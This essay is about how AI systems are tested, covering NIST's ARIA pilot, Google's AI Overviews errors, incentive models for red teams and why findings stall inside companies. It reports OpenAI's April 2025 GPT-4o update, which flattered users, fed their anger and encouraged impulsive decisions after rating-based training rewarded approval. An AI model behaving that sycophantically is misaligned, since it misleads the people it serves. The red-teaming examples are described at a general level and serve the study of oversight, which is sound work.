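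Five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Each application did one or more of three harmless tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals to suit a person's diet, or planning a trip. NIST used these as substitutes for more serious risks. For instance, a plot twist stood in for private or dangerous information that a system should withhold.

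NIST's (2025) testing materials show how closely the tasks matched. Red teamers had to get the meal planner either to suggest ingredients the user couldn't eat or to withhold food information it should have given. Field testers were to imagine they wanted to plan a meal around their own diet or preferences, and they chatted until they felt they had what they needed. For model testing, NIST used a script of eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July.

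But the two groups probably differed in more than their instructions. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people enrolled for the red teaming. Any adult living in the United States could join, but the organisers specifically invited AI researchers, security professionals and lawyers, among others. The published scores draw on the opinions of only 51 red teamers and 19 field testers, according to *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025).

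Annotators also judged the conversations. The researchers combined these judgements with the testers' ratings into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means a greater risk that the application doesn't do its job properly. They published results for three applications.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
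| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application did worst in a different kind of test. The television guide did badly in field testing because the field testers found it unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying, though they rated it zero, the best possible score, on revealing spoilers. Red teamers had more success than field testers at making the applications break their rules. The annotators' risk scores for rule-breaking were higher for red teaming than for field testing in all three applications: 5.40 against 3.26 for the television guide, 4.24 against 2.50 for the meal planner and 3.87 against 3.42 for the travel planner.

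This is what one would expect if attackers find broken safeguards and ordinary users find that a product isn't very useful. But the evidence is thin. The scores have no measure of uncertainty, and the researchers used medians for field testing but means for the other two levels. Some of the scores also look odd. For superfluous information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and about 7.4 in field testing, even though they are different products.

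The meal planner's 6.30 may reflect the script more than the product. Greenberg and colleagues note that the figure comes from a small sample. They suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators caught, that the application may handle isolated automated prompts poorly, or that the prompts may not resemble real meal planning. The script does contain lines such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which make little sense outside a longer conversation.

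NIST expects field testing with a large number of ordinary interactions to reveal whether, how often and for whom a system does harm or good. The pilot was too small for this. If all 19 field testers had used the same application once without trouble, its failure rate could still have been about 15%. NIST also describes the setting as "pseudo-real world conditions", so even a much larger test would only approximate how people actually use the system.

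In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. They found 139 new ways to make the systems fail. That is a lot for two days' work, but the number doesn't show how many of these failures would affect ordinary users.

Even for tasks as simple as avoiding spoilers, it wasn't always clear what counted as a failure. In 111 of 964 initial judgements, the ARIA annotators answered that they couldn't determine whether the application had broken its rules.

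### The GPT-4o update that users liked

People are especially unlikely to report a failure they enjoy. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got through the company's checks.

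OpenAI had run automated tests on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also talked to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". None of them explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

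OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update because of a few people's impressions, even though the update had done well in tests. It released the update, mainly because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B tests over these impressions, or "vibe checks".

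The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. OpenAI watched user feedback and internal signals for two days and saw that the model was not behaving as intended. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

The A/B test sampled ordinary use, and this problem can't have been rare if OpenAI recognised it within days. The test missed it because the company was measuring approval, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a person who has just heard that his plan is brilliant has no reason to press thumbs-down.

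The formula can take account of this. If users recognise and report only a proportion r of the failures they meet, the chance of hearing about a flaw at least once falls to

1 − (1 − qr)^n

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives a harmfully flattering reply in 1 of 100 conversations and that 1 in 1,000 of the people who receive one complains. A trial of 5,000 conversations will contain about 50 such replies, but the company has only a 5% chance of receiving any complaints. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had one conversation a week with the model after its release, the same rates would produce about 5,000 complaints a week.

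Training probably made the problem worse. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, and OpenAI believes this helped weaken the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating to judge the result, so it partly measured how well the model had learned to please people.

The staff who felt something was wrong don't fit neatly into either kind of testing. They weren't attacking the model, but unlike ordinary users, they knew how OpenAI wanted it to behave. Assigning people to break the model might not have helped, because OpenAI's safety tests focused mostly on harm by malicious users, and the people at risk from a flattering chatbot had no bad intentions.

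This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't give the size of the A/B test or the number of staff who had doubts. But it describes the company's mistakes in detail, and OpenAI changed its policy as a result. OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and give direct feedback. This should raise r, since volunteers who know they are testing are more likely to report what bothers them. Whether people can use a system naturally while also looking for its faults is a separate problem.

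### Google's AI Overviews in May 2024

A year earlier, Google's problem had been rare failures. In mid-May 2024 it began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results in the United States, and people soon shared screenshots of absurd answers. The Associated Press article *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* reported that many of the errors were silly but others were dangerous falsehoods.

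Search Engine Land reported that Google had tested the feature "extensively" before release. Google (2024) wrote that there was nothing quite like having millions of people use it and make many searches that nobody had made before. Google also noticed nonsensical searches that seemed designed to produce errors, and said that many of the screenshots were fake.

The best-known example is the question "How many rocks should I eat?" According to a Google post quoted in Pixel Envy's *Google Comments on Its Sloppy Summaries*, practically nobody had asked Google this before the screenshots spread. Few web pages discuss the question seriously. One page that addressed it was satire, which had also appeared on a geological software company's site, and the system treated it as serious.

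A test that sampled past searches would almost never have included the question about rocks, but a tester who liked absurd questions might have asked it early on. After the release, the public did both kinds of testing at once. Most people searched as usual while some tried to make the feature look foolish, and Google received the results mixed together.

Google defended AI Overviews by saying that it had found content policy violations on fewer than 1 in 7 million unique queries that produced an overview, a figure that Search Engine Roundtable quoted. If that rate is right, no plausible trial before release would have established it, since by the 3/n rule Google would have needed about 21 million queries without a violation. The figure leaves out wrong answers that don't violate the policy and violations that Google didn't find. Because it is based on unique queries, a bad answer shown to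 a million people who typed the same words may count only once.

The figure is also specific to the time when it was measured. After the screenshots spread, many people wanted to try a question that almost nobody had asked before. This changed the usage distribution, even though the system's reply to the question was no worse.

### When a determined attacker makes frequency irrelevant

Security specialists might object that how often ordinary users trigger a flaw is the wrong measure of the risk from attackers. An attacker searches for a request that works and repeats it as often as he likes, so he can exploit flaw B against a hospital even if nurses trigger it in only 1 of 10 million conversations.

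The objection is right about flaw B. An attacker who succeeds in 1 of 100 attempts and is willing to make 500 will almost certainly get a patient's record. The attacker's chances don't depend on how often nurses run into the flaw.

One possible reply is to include attackers in the usage distribution. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 conversations is an attack and that 1 in 100 attacks succeeds. Flaw B then occurs in about 1 in a million conversations, or once every ten days at 100,000 conversations a day. Flaw A occurs ten times a day, which is a hundred times as often, so flaw B would be more important only if one stolen record did more than a hundred times as much harm as one missing drug. Frankl and colleagues allow for something like this when they suggest applying their results separately to failures of different severity.

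That reply is weak because the number of attacks can change suddenly. If somebody publishes the method, flaw B could go from once every ten days to hundreds of times a day, as the question about rocks did, but these people would be looking for patient records. Flaw A would still occur ten times a day. A company can therefore plan around the measured rate of flaw A, but any rate it calculates for flaw B may be out of date within days. If one successful attack does serious or irreversible harm, and an attacker can keep trying or share what he has learned, the company should fix the flaw however rarely ordinary users encounter it.

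But the objection applies only to failures that an attacker would want to cause. The hospital assistant can leave out a drug without being attacked, and GPT-4o flattered ordinary users. How many people such failures hurt depends largely on how often they happen in ordinary use. A company that tested only against determined attackers would still have released the GPT-4o update, and it would miss flaw A more than 95% of the time.

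Frequency matters in security too, because it determines how many attempts an attacker needs. If the company makes flaw B a thousand times harder to trigger, so that 1 in 100,000 attempts succeeds, an attacker will need about 300,000 attempts for a 95% chance of success. That gives the company time to notice him and lock him out. A red team can estimate how many attempts a flaw takes, at least for attackers with its own skills, if it records failed attempts as well as successful ones. In a questionnaire, NIST asked the ARIA red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it had taken. With answers like these, a hospital could distinguish a flaw that any visitor might find in a minute from one that would take a specialist a month.

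## Whether one person should both use and attack a system

The company that makes the hospital assistant could try to save money by having one nurse do both kinds of testing. She would use the assistant as usual when handing over her patients, and try to make it fail whenever she had a spare moment. The alternative is role separation, which gives each job to a different person. The main reason to separate the jobs is that the nurse has limited time and would probably spend nearly all of it on one of them. The main drawback is that a separate attacker may know nothing about nursing.

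### Two jobs competing for the same hours

Suppose an hour of productive use earns a tester 1 unit, and an hour of searching turns up a flaw with probability 0.05. If the company pays b for each finding, an hour of searching earns 0.05b on average. That matches an hour of productive use when

0.05 × b = 1

so a finding has to pay at least 20. Below that, a tester who cares only about her pay won't search at all.

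The payment per finding has to rise as testing goes on, because the easy flaws run out. Once the chance of finding a flaw in an hour has dropped to 0.01, each finding has to pay 100. Testers who dislike an irregular income will want more. Even at the original rate, someone who searches 40 hours a week will find nothing in about one week out of eight.

A bigger bonus doesn't balance the two jobs either. At 30 units per finding, searching earns 1.5 units an hour, so the same tester stops using the assistant for work. She is willing to divide her week only if a finding pays exactly 20 units, and nobody knows the chance of finding a flaw well enough to set that figure.

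Pressures other than pay can also lead someone to put using a system ahead of attacking it. At the end of a shift, a nurse has patients to hand over and a colleague waiting to take them, but nobody is waiting for her to find a flaw in the system. Even if the company pays her the same for either task, she will do the handovers first and may never get round to looking for flaws.

### When only one job produces results that anyone can count

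*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a general theory of how to pay people who have more than one task. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher has a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking because the tests cover only basic skills.

In their model, a worker divides her effort among several tasks, and effort spent on one makes every other task more of a burden. Her employer can't see the effort. It can pay her a fixed wage plus a rate for whatever results it is able to measure. She will work on two tasks at once only if

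a₁ = a₂ = C′(t₁ + t₂)

Here a₁ and a₂ are her extra earnings from a little more effort on each task, t₁ and t₂ are the effort she already puts into them, and C′ is the added burden of a little more effort. If a₁ is higher than a₂, she moves her effort to the first task, as the tester did when a finding paid 30.

If nobody can measure the results of the second task, the employer can't pay for them, so a₂ is zero. Any bonus for the first task will then make the worker abandon the second. An employer who needs the second task done should therefore pay no bonus for the first, however accurately it can measure that task's results. In the model, a fixed wage still gets both tasks done, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as their employer asks. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the bonus should be for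 any other task that competes with it.

The nurse's two jobs fit this description fairly well. The company can count the failures she reproduces, but it can't measure how attentively she reads an ordinary summary, and she needs that attention to notice the changed dose in the last line. If the company pays her per failure, she will probably reproduce more failures and read ordinary summaries less attentively.

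The company can avoid the problem by splitting the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer with two equally able workers and many small tasks, and find that each task should belong to only one of them. A bonus that depends on luck makes a worker's income uncertain, and the employer has to compensate her for that. If two people share responsibility for a task, the employer has to compensate both.

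They also find that the employer should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other worker the rest. The first can then have strong bonuses without neglecting anything important. The second should have weaker bonuses and a somewhat lighter workload. Since the two workers are identical, this is a reason to divide the jobs even between two engineers from the same product team, not just between nurses and security specialists, whose skills differ.

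However, the theory divides work by how easy it is to measure, so it supports separating use from attack only if attacks produce the more measurable results. That is true of a leaked patient record, but less true of a vague sense that the assistant's advice is unsafe. Holmstrom and Milgrom say their model exaggerates an employer's freedom to group tasks, since the speed of a job, for example, can't always be separated from its quality. Using a system can't always be separated from noticing its faults, either. The evidence they cite comes from sales forces and fast-food restaurants, so it supports claims about red teams only indirectly.

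Their result also depends on the tasks competing with each other. If doing one task makes the other easier for the worker, the employer has more reason to reward the one it can measure. A nurse who has used the assistant for a month may find it much easier to think of ways to break it, which would be a reason to let her both use and test it.

It would be cheaper for the hospital to take the nurse off the ward for two hours, and ask her to do nothing but attack a test copy of the assistant, than to hire a second person. With no patients to hand over, she would not have to give up useful work to search for flaws. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that an employer can encourage a task by removing whatever competes with it. They also assume that banning an activity is easier than limiting it, which is why an office might forbid personal phone calls altogether instead of counting the minutes.

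### Paying two people to argue opposite sides

The two jobs compete for time, but they can also conflict more directly, when success at one cancels the reward for the other. Dewatripont and Tirole studied this situation in *Advocates* (1999), and Tirole had already set out a simple version in *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993).

Suppose the hospital has the assistant on one ward and must decide whether to extend it to every ward, withdraw it or keep it on that ward. An investigator can look for evidence that the assistant helps patients and for evidence that it harms them. Each search takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds with probability x. If the investigator finds evidence on only one side, the hospital acts on it. If there is evidence on both sides or neither, the hospital keeps the assistant on the one ward.

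The hospital can't tell how hard the investigator worked or define good evidence in a contract in advance, so it can only make her pay depend on its decision. She receives a bonus only if the hospital extends or withdraws the assistant. If she also received one when the hospital made no change, she could earn it by doing nothing.

If she searches one side, she has a probability x of being paid. If she searches both, she is paid only when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The second search therefore changes her chance of payment by

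2x(1 − x) − x = x(1 − 2x)

When x is above one half, this is negative, which means the second search is more likely to ruin her case than to make one. Tirole shows that no payment based on the decision will persuade her to do both searches. When x is below one half, a bonus of at least 1/(x(1 − 2x)) can persuade her, but that minimum becomes very large as x approaches one half.

With two investigators, the hospital can pay one only if it extends the assistant and the other only if it withdraws it. Neither has a reason to hold back evidence for her own side, because it can only help her. If both search, each has a probability x(1 − x) of being paid, so a bonus of 1/(x(1 − x)) gives each exactly 1 unit on average, which covers her effort. The following figures come from these formulas.

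| Chance that a search succeeds | Average pay needed for one person to search both sides | Average pay needed for two advocates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.67 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.6 | no bonus is enough | 2 |

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) sets out the argument's assumptions. It assumes that pay depends on the decision because nobody can verify effort or evidence well enough to put it in a contract. It also assumes that the investigators can't forge or hide evidence, that they don't mind risk, and that the employer can't fine them. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) points out that the employer must also be able to commit in advance to paying by outcome. It studies experts who can keep quiet about what they find, which is a serious possibility when somebody's bonus depends on the hospital extending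 the assistant.

The assumption about evidence matters most for red teams, and it often doesn't hold. A company can usually check a finding by having someone else reproduce it, and can then pay for it directly. Tirole notes that if the employer can do this, one investigator is as good as two. In the hospital example, the employer could promise the investigator 1/x for each piece of evidence, whichever side it favours, and the average total would again be 2. The argument for two advocates is therefore weak for a leaked patient record, but stronger for evidence that people have to weigh, such as whether the assistant makes handovers safer overall.

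The argument for separation is strongest for people whose rewards already depend on the decision. A product manager who will be promoted if the assistant goes to every ward is in effect an advocate for extending it. Asking him to look for reasons to withdraw it as well would be asking him to work against his own interests. But a nurse who uses the assistant isn't arguing for anything, so the argument supports separating promoters from critics more clearly than it supports separating users from attackers.

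Two advocates also cost more if evidence can turn up at different times. Suppose the critic finds a serious failure in the first week. Her colleague can no longer get the assistant extended to every ward, so the colleague has no reason to keep searching, even though evidence in the assistant's favor might still save it. To keep the colleague searching, the hospital would have to pay her even if it left things as they are, and she might then collect the money without working. Beniers and colleagues show that the hospital can avoid this waste by having the two search in turn, because it can set the second person's bonus after seeing what the first has found. However, the decision then takes longer or less searching gets done.

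People seem able to play such roles roughly as theory predicts. *Information gatekeepers* (2011) reports a laboratory experiment on a related game, in which two adversaries decided how much costly evidence to collect. They departed from the predicted choice about 15% of the time, more often by collecting too much than too little. Each also collected more when their own costs were low and their opponent's were high. This shows that people respond to such incentives in a simplified game, but the experiment was very different from a test of two professionals with a chatbot.

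*Partisan Advocates*, a paper in the Bulletin of Economic Research, extends the theory to contracts that can reward information as well as decisions. It concludes that partisans cost less to hire than impartial investigators, presumably because they already want to find the evidence. A company applying this finding would look for a critic who really distrusts the assistant.

### What a separate attacker doesn't know

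The security specialist can imagine what an intruder would try, but she can't easily picture the daily work of a hospital ward. She doesn't know which abbreviations the doctors use, which line of a summary a tired nurse reads first or how often patients change wards mid-shift. Because she doesn't know that these details matter, she has no reason to test them.

Flaw A, which makes the assistant leave out a drug listed under an old brand name, shows how serious this drawback could be. A security specialist would probably miss it in 500 attacks. Suppose the company instead asks a nurse to make the assistant fail. She knows that some older doctors on her ward still write the old names, and wonders whether the software recognises them. If even 1 in 20 of her attempts triggers the flaw, she would need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of finding it, rather than about 30,000 ordinary conversations.

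The 1 in 20 is invented, but the reason for the improvement is plausible. In ordinary use, the nurse might know the old names but never think to test them, while the specialist is trying to cause a failure but doesn't know the names. The outsourcing firm that placed recruited users among its professional testers may have wanted to combine users' knowledge with testers' intent to cause failures.

This is a good reason to have attackers who know the work, but a weaker one for letting the same person use and attack the system at the same time. The nurse who tries 60 awkward handovers isn't doing her normal job, so the company shouldn't count those conversations as a sample of ordinary use.

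The order of the two jobs probably matters too. After a week of looking for weaknesses, the nurse knows which questions the assistant handles badly and may avoid them or check the answers more carefully than her colleagues would. Switching from ordinary use to attack is easier than switching back. If a hospital can spare only a few nurses, it should have them use the assistant normally first and attack it afterwards.

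Separation can also leave problems unreported, because each tester is less likely to report a problem if she thinks someone else is looking for it. A nurse who sees another patient's name appear on the screen may assume that the security people know about it. The specialist may notice an odd dose and assume that a clinician will check it.

### Whether an assigned critic is only acting

Another objection to separate attackers is that they criticise because it is their job. The Catholic Church's devil's advocate argued against making somebody a saint whether or not he himself had doubts, and companies have used the same role to keep groups from agreeing too quickly. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared such critics with people who sincerely disagreed.

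Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which each participant considered a compensation case and saw arguments that seemed to come from other members of her group, but that the researchers had programmed beforehand. On the first ballot, she learned that two others shared her preference for low compensation. In one version, a third person, B, agreed too. In the others, B made the same arguments for high compensation, but some participants believed this was B's real opinion, while others learned that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate.

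Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. The researchers counted the thoughts and separated the participants' own from those that paraphrased other people or the case materials. The devil's advocate mainly led participants to think of more support for the view they already held and did little to make them think in new directions.

Participants in that experiment didn't know what the devil's advocate really believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports a second experiment, which compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one known to agree with his assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose view was unknown. This time the researchers also measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. The sincere dissenter had a better effect than any of the advocates.

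If even the advocate who really held the view he was defending was less effective than an ordinary dissenter, sincerity alone isn't enough, and being given the role may itself weaken the effect. A company that hires a real sceptic and then announces that he is there to be sceptical may lose some of the benefit of his dissent. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that true disagreement stimulates other people's thinking, and that you can't argue with someone who is pretending.

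These experiments are weaker evidence against red teams than they may seem, because they measured how criticism affects the people who hear it. The researchers wrote the arguments, so the experiments couldn't show whether an assigned critic is worse at finding faults. If the security specialist makes the assistant display the wrong patient's record, an engineer can repeat her steps and see the record for himself, whether or not she was sincere.

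Sincerity matters more when a finding depends on judgement. Suppose the specialist, playing a nurse, reports that the change of dose should come first in the summary. The engineer can answer that she is only guessing what nurses want, and he may come away with more arguments for his own layout. He would find it harder to dismiss a nurse who has just missed the change of dose on her own ward. Companies should therefore let ordinary users report such problems directly, in their own words, rather than through a red team.

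Assigned dissent can also be useful, and how a company organises it matters. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates a plan against a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to make their plans. The study was small, and it compared only two assigned methods, so it can't show how either compares with sincere disagreement.

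### Microsoft's mixed teams

Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications*, a guide for companies that build on its AI models, recommends a single team of people "with both benign and adversarial mindsets". Testers with security experience look for ways to attack the product, while people who use the product and had no part in developing it look for harms that regular users might encounter. For a chatbot that helps health-care providers, the guide suggests including medical experts. Microsoft had looked for both kinds of problem when it tested the new Bing.

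The guide recommends a mixed team, but not necessarily that each person both use and attack the system. It suggests assigning testers to particular harms or features, for instance by having security experts work on attacks. It also says people testing harmless scenarios may need less time than those testing hostile ones. Less time is sensible for checking whether a scenario works at all, but it would be a mistake when looking for rare failures like flaw A.

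Companies can also switch testers' assignments between rounds to get fresh ideas, as long as the testers have time to learn their new job. For the hospital assistant, a nurse could test ordinary handovers in the first round and attack the assistant in the second, so that each session would have one clear purpose.

Microsoft suggests recording everything in a shared spreadsheet so that testers can learn from each other's examples and avoid repeating them. This would help the security specialist, who could read the nurse's complaint about old brand names and think of twenty variations. But the two would no longer be searching independently, so the company couldn't use the overlap between their findings to estimate how many flaws are left. If it wants that estimate, it should keep the lists separate for the first round and combine them afterwards.

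### Anthropic's separate tasks

Anthropic separated the tasks more strictly in 2022. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al.) describes two sets of conversations that crowdworkers produced to train a chatbot. For one set, workers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the other, they tried to draw out harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, as in the red-teaming exercise described earlier.

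Anthropic separated the tasks because helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. A model that refuses every request, for example, is harmless but useless. A worker who judged both at once would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other, and different workers would decide differently. With separate tasks, Anthropic knew what each choice meant and could decide how to combine the two sets of choices.

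Because the attackers always chose the worse reply, their conversations contained little guidance on how to handle a difficult request well, and neither task asked workers to look for a reply that was both safe and useful under pressure. This was a problem for training a model, but a hospital testing an assistant would have a similar one. If a patient's frightened relative demands information from the assistant, the nurse's ordinary handovers won't cover the case, and the specialist will record only whether the assistant reveals something it shouldn't. Somebody also has to check whether the answer was kind and told the relative whom to ask.

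Anthropic's practice dates from several years ago, when it was collecting training data from people hired for short tasks. It is still a useful model for a company with many testers and little time to supervise them, because one instruction per session is hard to misunderstand.

### Clinicians as attackers in a military pilot

The US Defense Department has tried having people who know the work act as attackers. In January 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced the results of a military medicine pilot run with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. More than 200 clinical providers and health-care analysts tested three well-known language models for possible use in summarizing clinical notes and as a medical advice chatbot. They reported more than 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases.

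That is about four findings per person, and it shows that large numbers of clinicians can do adversarial testing. The department announced no comparison with security specialists testing the same models, so we can't tell whether clinicians did it better than anyone else. The department called the weaknesses potential, so 800 is not a count of confirmed faults, and some people may well have reported the same problem.

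The clinicians had clinical knowledge like the nurse's, but they were assigned to attack the system, as the specialist was, and had no patients waiting. If the software company copied the pilot, it could ask three nurses to spend two hours each attacking a test copy of the assistant. If each attempt took six minutes, the upper limit for a conversation in Anthropic's exercise, the nurses would make 60 attempts in total, enough for a good chance of finding flaw A.

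### Choosing an arrangement for the hospital

The company should use separate people if it pays testers by results or wants to know how often the assistant fails in ordinary use. Nurses on the ward would receive their normal wage, use the assistant for real handovers, and have an easy way to report anything that bothers them. A security specialist would attack a copy with invented patients, and the company could pay her partly for what she finds. Separate people are also better when an attack takes skills a nurse couldn't learn in an afternoon, or when a decision about the product depends on somebody arguing against it.

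Separate sessions make more sense when few people who know the work are available. A small company may have access to only three or four nurses, and it would be wasteful to use them solely as ordinary users. They should use the assistant normally for a few weeks and then attack it away from the ward, in time set aside for this and on a fixed wage. The same arrangement would suit a company with no security specialist, though it shouldn't expect nurses to find faults like flaw B.

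A mixed team is worth the extra cost when a failure depends on knowledge that no single tester has. The nurse may know that patients often move between wards mid-shift, and the specialist may know that software is often slow to update who can see which records. Together they might ask whether staff on the old ward can still open a patient's notes an hour after the move. Paying them individually for findings would be unwise, because each would then have a reason to keep what she knows to herself.

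Under any of these arrangements, the company should record what each tester was trying to do in every conversation. Suppose a nurse uses the assistant to hand over eight patients, then spends ten minutes trying to confuse it. Unless the log marks where the attack began, the assistant will look worse than it is on the ward. With that record, the company can use the handovers to estimate how often ordinary ones fail, and the attack to find faults.

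## Where a red team sits in the company and what happens to its findings

Suppose the security specialist gets the hospital assistant to show her the record of a patient on another ward. She has found flaw B, but the hospital is no safer yet. Somebody has to write the failure down, reproduce it, rate how serious it is, find an owner for it, repair it, test the repair and decide whether the product can go out. Different people usually control these steps, and any of these people can delay the process, sometimes for good reasons. How often that happens depends partly on where the red team sits in the company and who it reports to.

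### From report to release

A finding can stall with the tester, who may write too little for others to reproduce it or leave it out to avoid an argument. Professional teams have this problem too. The DoD Inspector General's *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012) criticised the US Defense Department's cyber red teams for not reporting vulnerabilities effectively to the organisations they had tested. The organisations had also left some of the vulnerabilities uncorrected.

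A tester's instructions can have the same effect. At a social media company, four testers divided up a list of banned keywords and checked whether a bot that comments on users' posts would use them. One tester told Ren and colleagues that the team's discussions never went beyond the list. If the bot wrote something cruel without using a listed word, the testers might not have counted it as a finding.

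Next, an engineer tries to reproduce the failure. A chatbot doesn't give the same answer every time, so suppose the specialist's exact steps cause the failure once in 20 tries. If the engineer tries ten times, the chance he never sees the failure is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and he may close the report as a mistake. The table also shows what happens if the steps cause the failure only once in 100 tries.

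| Number of tries | Chance of seeing nothing if the steps work 1 time in 20 | Chance of seeing nothing if they work 1 time in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |
| 300 | almost zero | 5% |

An honest engineer can therefore stall a real finding by giving up early. The specialist can make this less likely by recording how many tries she needed and which version of the assistant she used.

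Then someone has to decide how serious the failure is. The product manager may call flaw B minor because nurses almost never trigger it, while the specialist answers that a determined attacker will. Both are right, but the rating often determines whether the company fixes the flaw before or after release, so it shouldn't be set by someone whose promotion depends on the release date.

Some companies rate harms by whether regulators will punish them. A woman who tests AI-generated content for an online shop told Ren and colleagues that her company wouldn't be the least compliant in its industry but would "aim to be the second least". The company reasoned that regulators would then leave it alone and customers would get a better product. Under that policy, a harm that no regulator punishes will get a low rating, even if it affects many people.

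A serious finding can still go unfixed because nobody owns it. For example, the wrong patient's record may appear because the search software fetched it, the model repeated it or the hospital set its access permissions badly, and the three groups responsible can blame one another. Microsoft divides the work clearly. In the Microsoft Research podcast, Westerhoff calls her red team, which finds problems, an "indicator light" and the product team, which fixes them, the "mechanic". A separate platform-security group builds protections that work across many products.

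AI systems are harder to repair than most software. A programmer can often fix an ordinary security flaw with a small change to the code, but as Sinha and colleagues point out, many of the best-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For example, researchers have worked for more than a decade on images designed to fool image-recognition models and have made little progress. When there is no fix, a company can only make the failure rarer or limit the damage. It could restrict the hospital assistant's search software to records of patients on the nurse's list, so that the model never receives anything it shouldn't reveal.

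When nobody can fix a weakness, Sinha and colleagues recommend recording it as a class, with a separate entry for each way of exploiting it. Otherwise a product team could block the one example in the report and mark the whole problem as solved.

Checking a fix takes many tries, just as reproducing the failure did. If the engineer changes something and then repeats the specialist's steps ten times without a failure, there was a 60% chance of that result even if the change did nothing. He needs about 60 clean tries to be reasonably confident that it worked. He also needs to vary the wording, since he may have blocked only the specialist's own phrasing. By then the red team may be busy with another product, and the product team may declare the problem fixed without consulting the red team.

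SecurityBrief US reports that Microsoft's RAMPART system turns red-team findings into automated tests that the company can rerun whenever the product changes. These tests only repeat old attacks, so somebody still has to look for new ones.

Finally, an executive decides whether to release the product. The executive can overrule everyone who reviewed it earlier, as OpenAI's decision-makers did when they released the flattering GPT-4o update despite the doubts of experienced staff. There may be good reasons to do so, such as when a failure does little harm and would take months to fix. But the executive should have to write down which findings are still open and why they are acceptable, because otherwise nobody can tell afterwards whether the executive knew about them.

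### Seventeen practitioners in China

Ren and colleagues provide the most detailed account of what happens to findings inside companies. They interviewed testers, a product manager, an expert in crisis management and five university researchers. Eleven interviewees described testing that began only after developers had built the product, and four described testing just before release.

Late testing makes findings unwelcome, because fixing a serious flaw at that stage means expensive rework and perhaps a missed release date. One tester at an outsourcing firm worked on an AI system that predicts the weather. His team managed to pause the sensors that supply the system and make it report disasters that hadn't happened. The managers were amused at first and thought the fake reports might attract attention on social media. When they understood what the attack meant, they were furious and ordered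 the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," the tester said. The flaw was in the system's basic design, and the blue team, which defends the system, couldn't fix it.

The boss of a tester at another outsourcing firm similarly suggested at the start that the red team shouldn't be too harsh. On the fifth day of testing, he hinted that they should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Both testers worked for firms that other organisations hire to test their systems, but working for an outside firm evidently didn't protect them from pressure.

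At a company that makes an app for trying on make-up and clothes virtually, people joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides. Early versions hadn't met Apple's App Store standards, which put everyone under pressure. This arrangement may be healthier than the other two, since nobody there seems to have told the testers to give in to the product side.

Red teams also tend to be small and junior. In one government project, six junior testers faced a blue team of seventeen senior engineers. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who reports that a senior engineer's design is unsafe depends on that engineer to take her seriously, and perhaps to recommend her for a job. Ren and colleagues also describe how disturbing material distresses testers, who often get no support from their employer.

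One red team gained influence by using ChatGPT to produce many versions of its test material, which made up for its lack of people. Eventually it led the exercises instead of the blue team.

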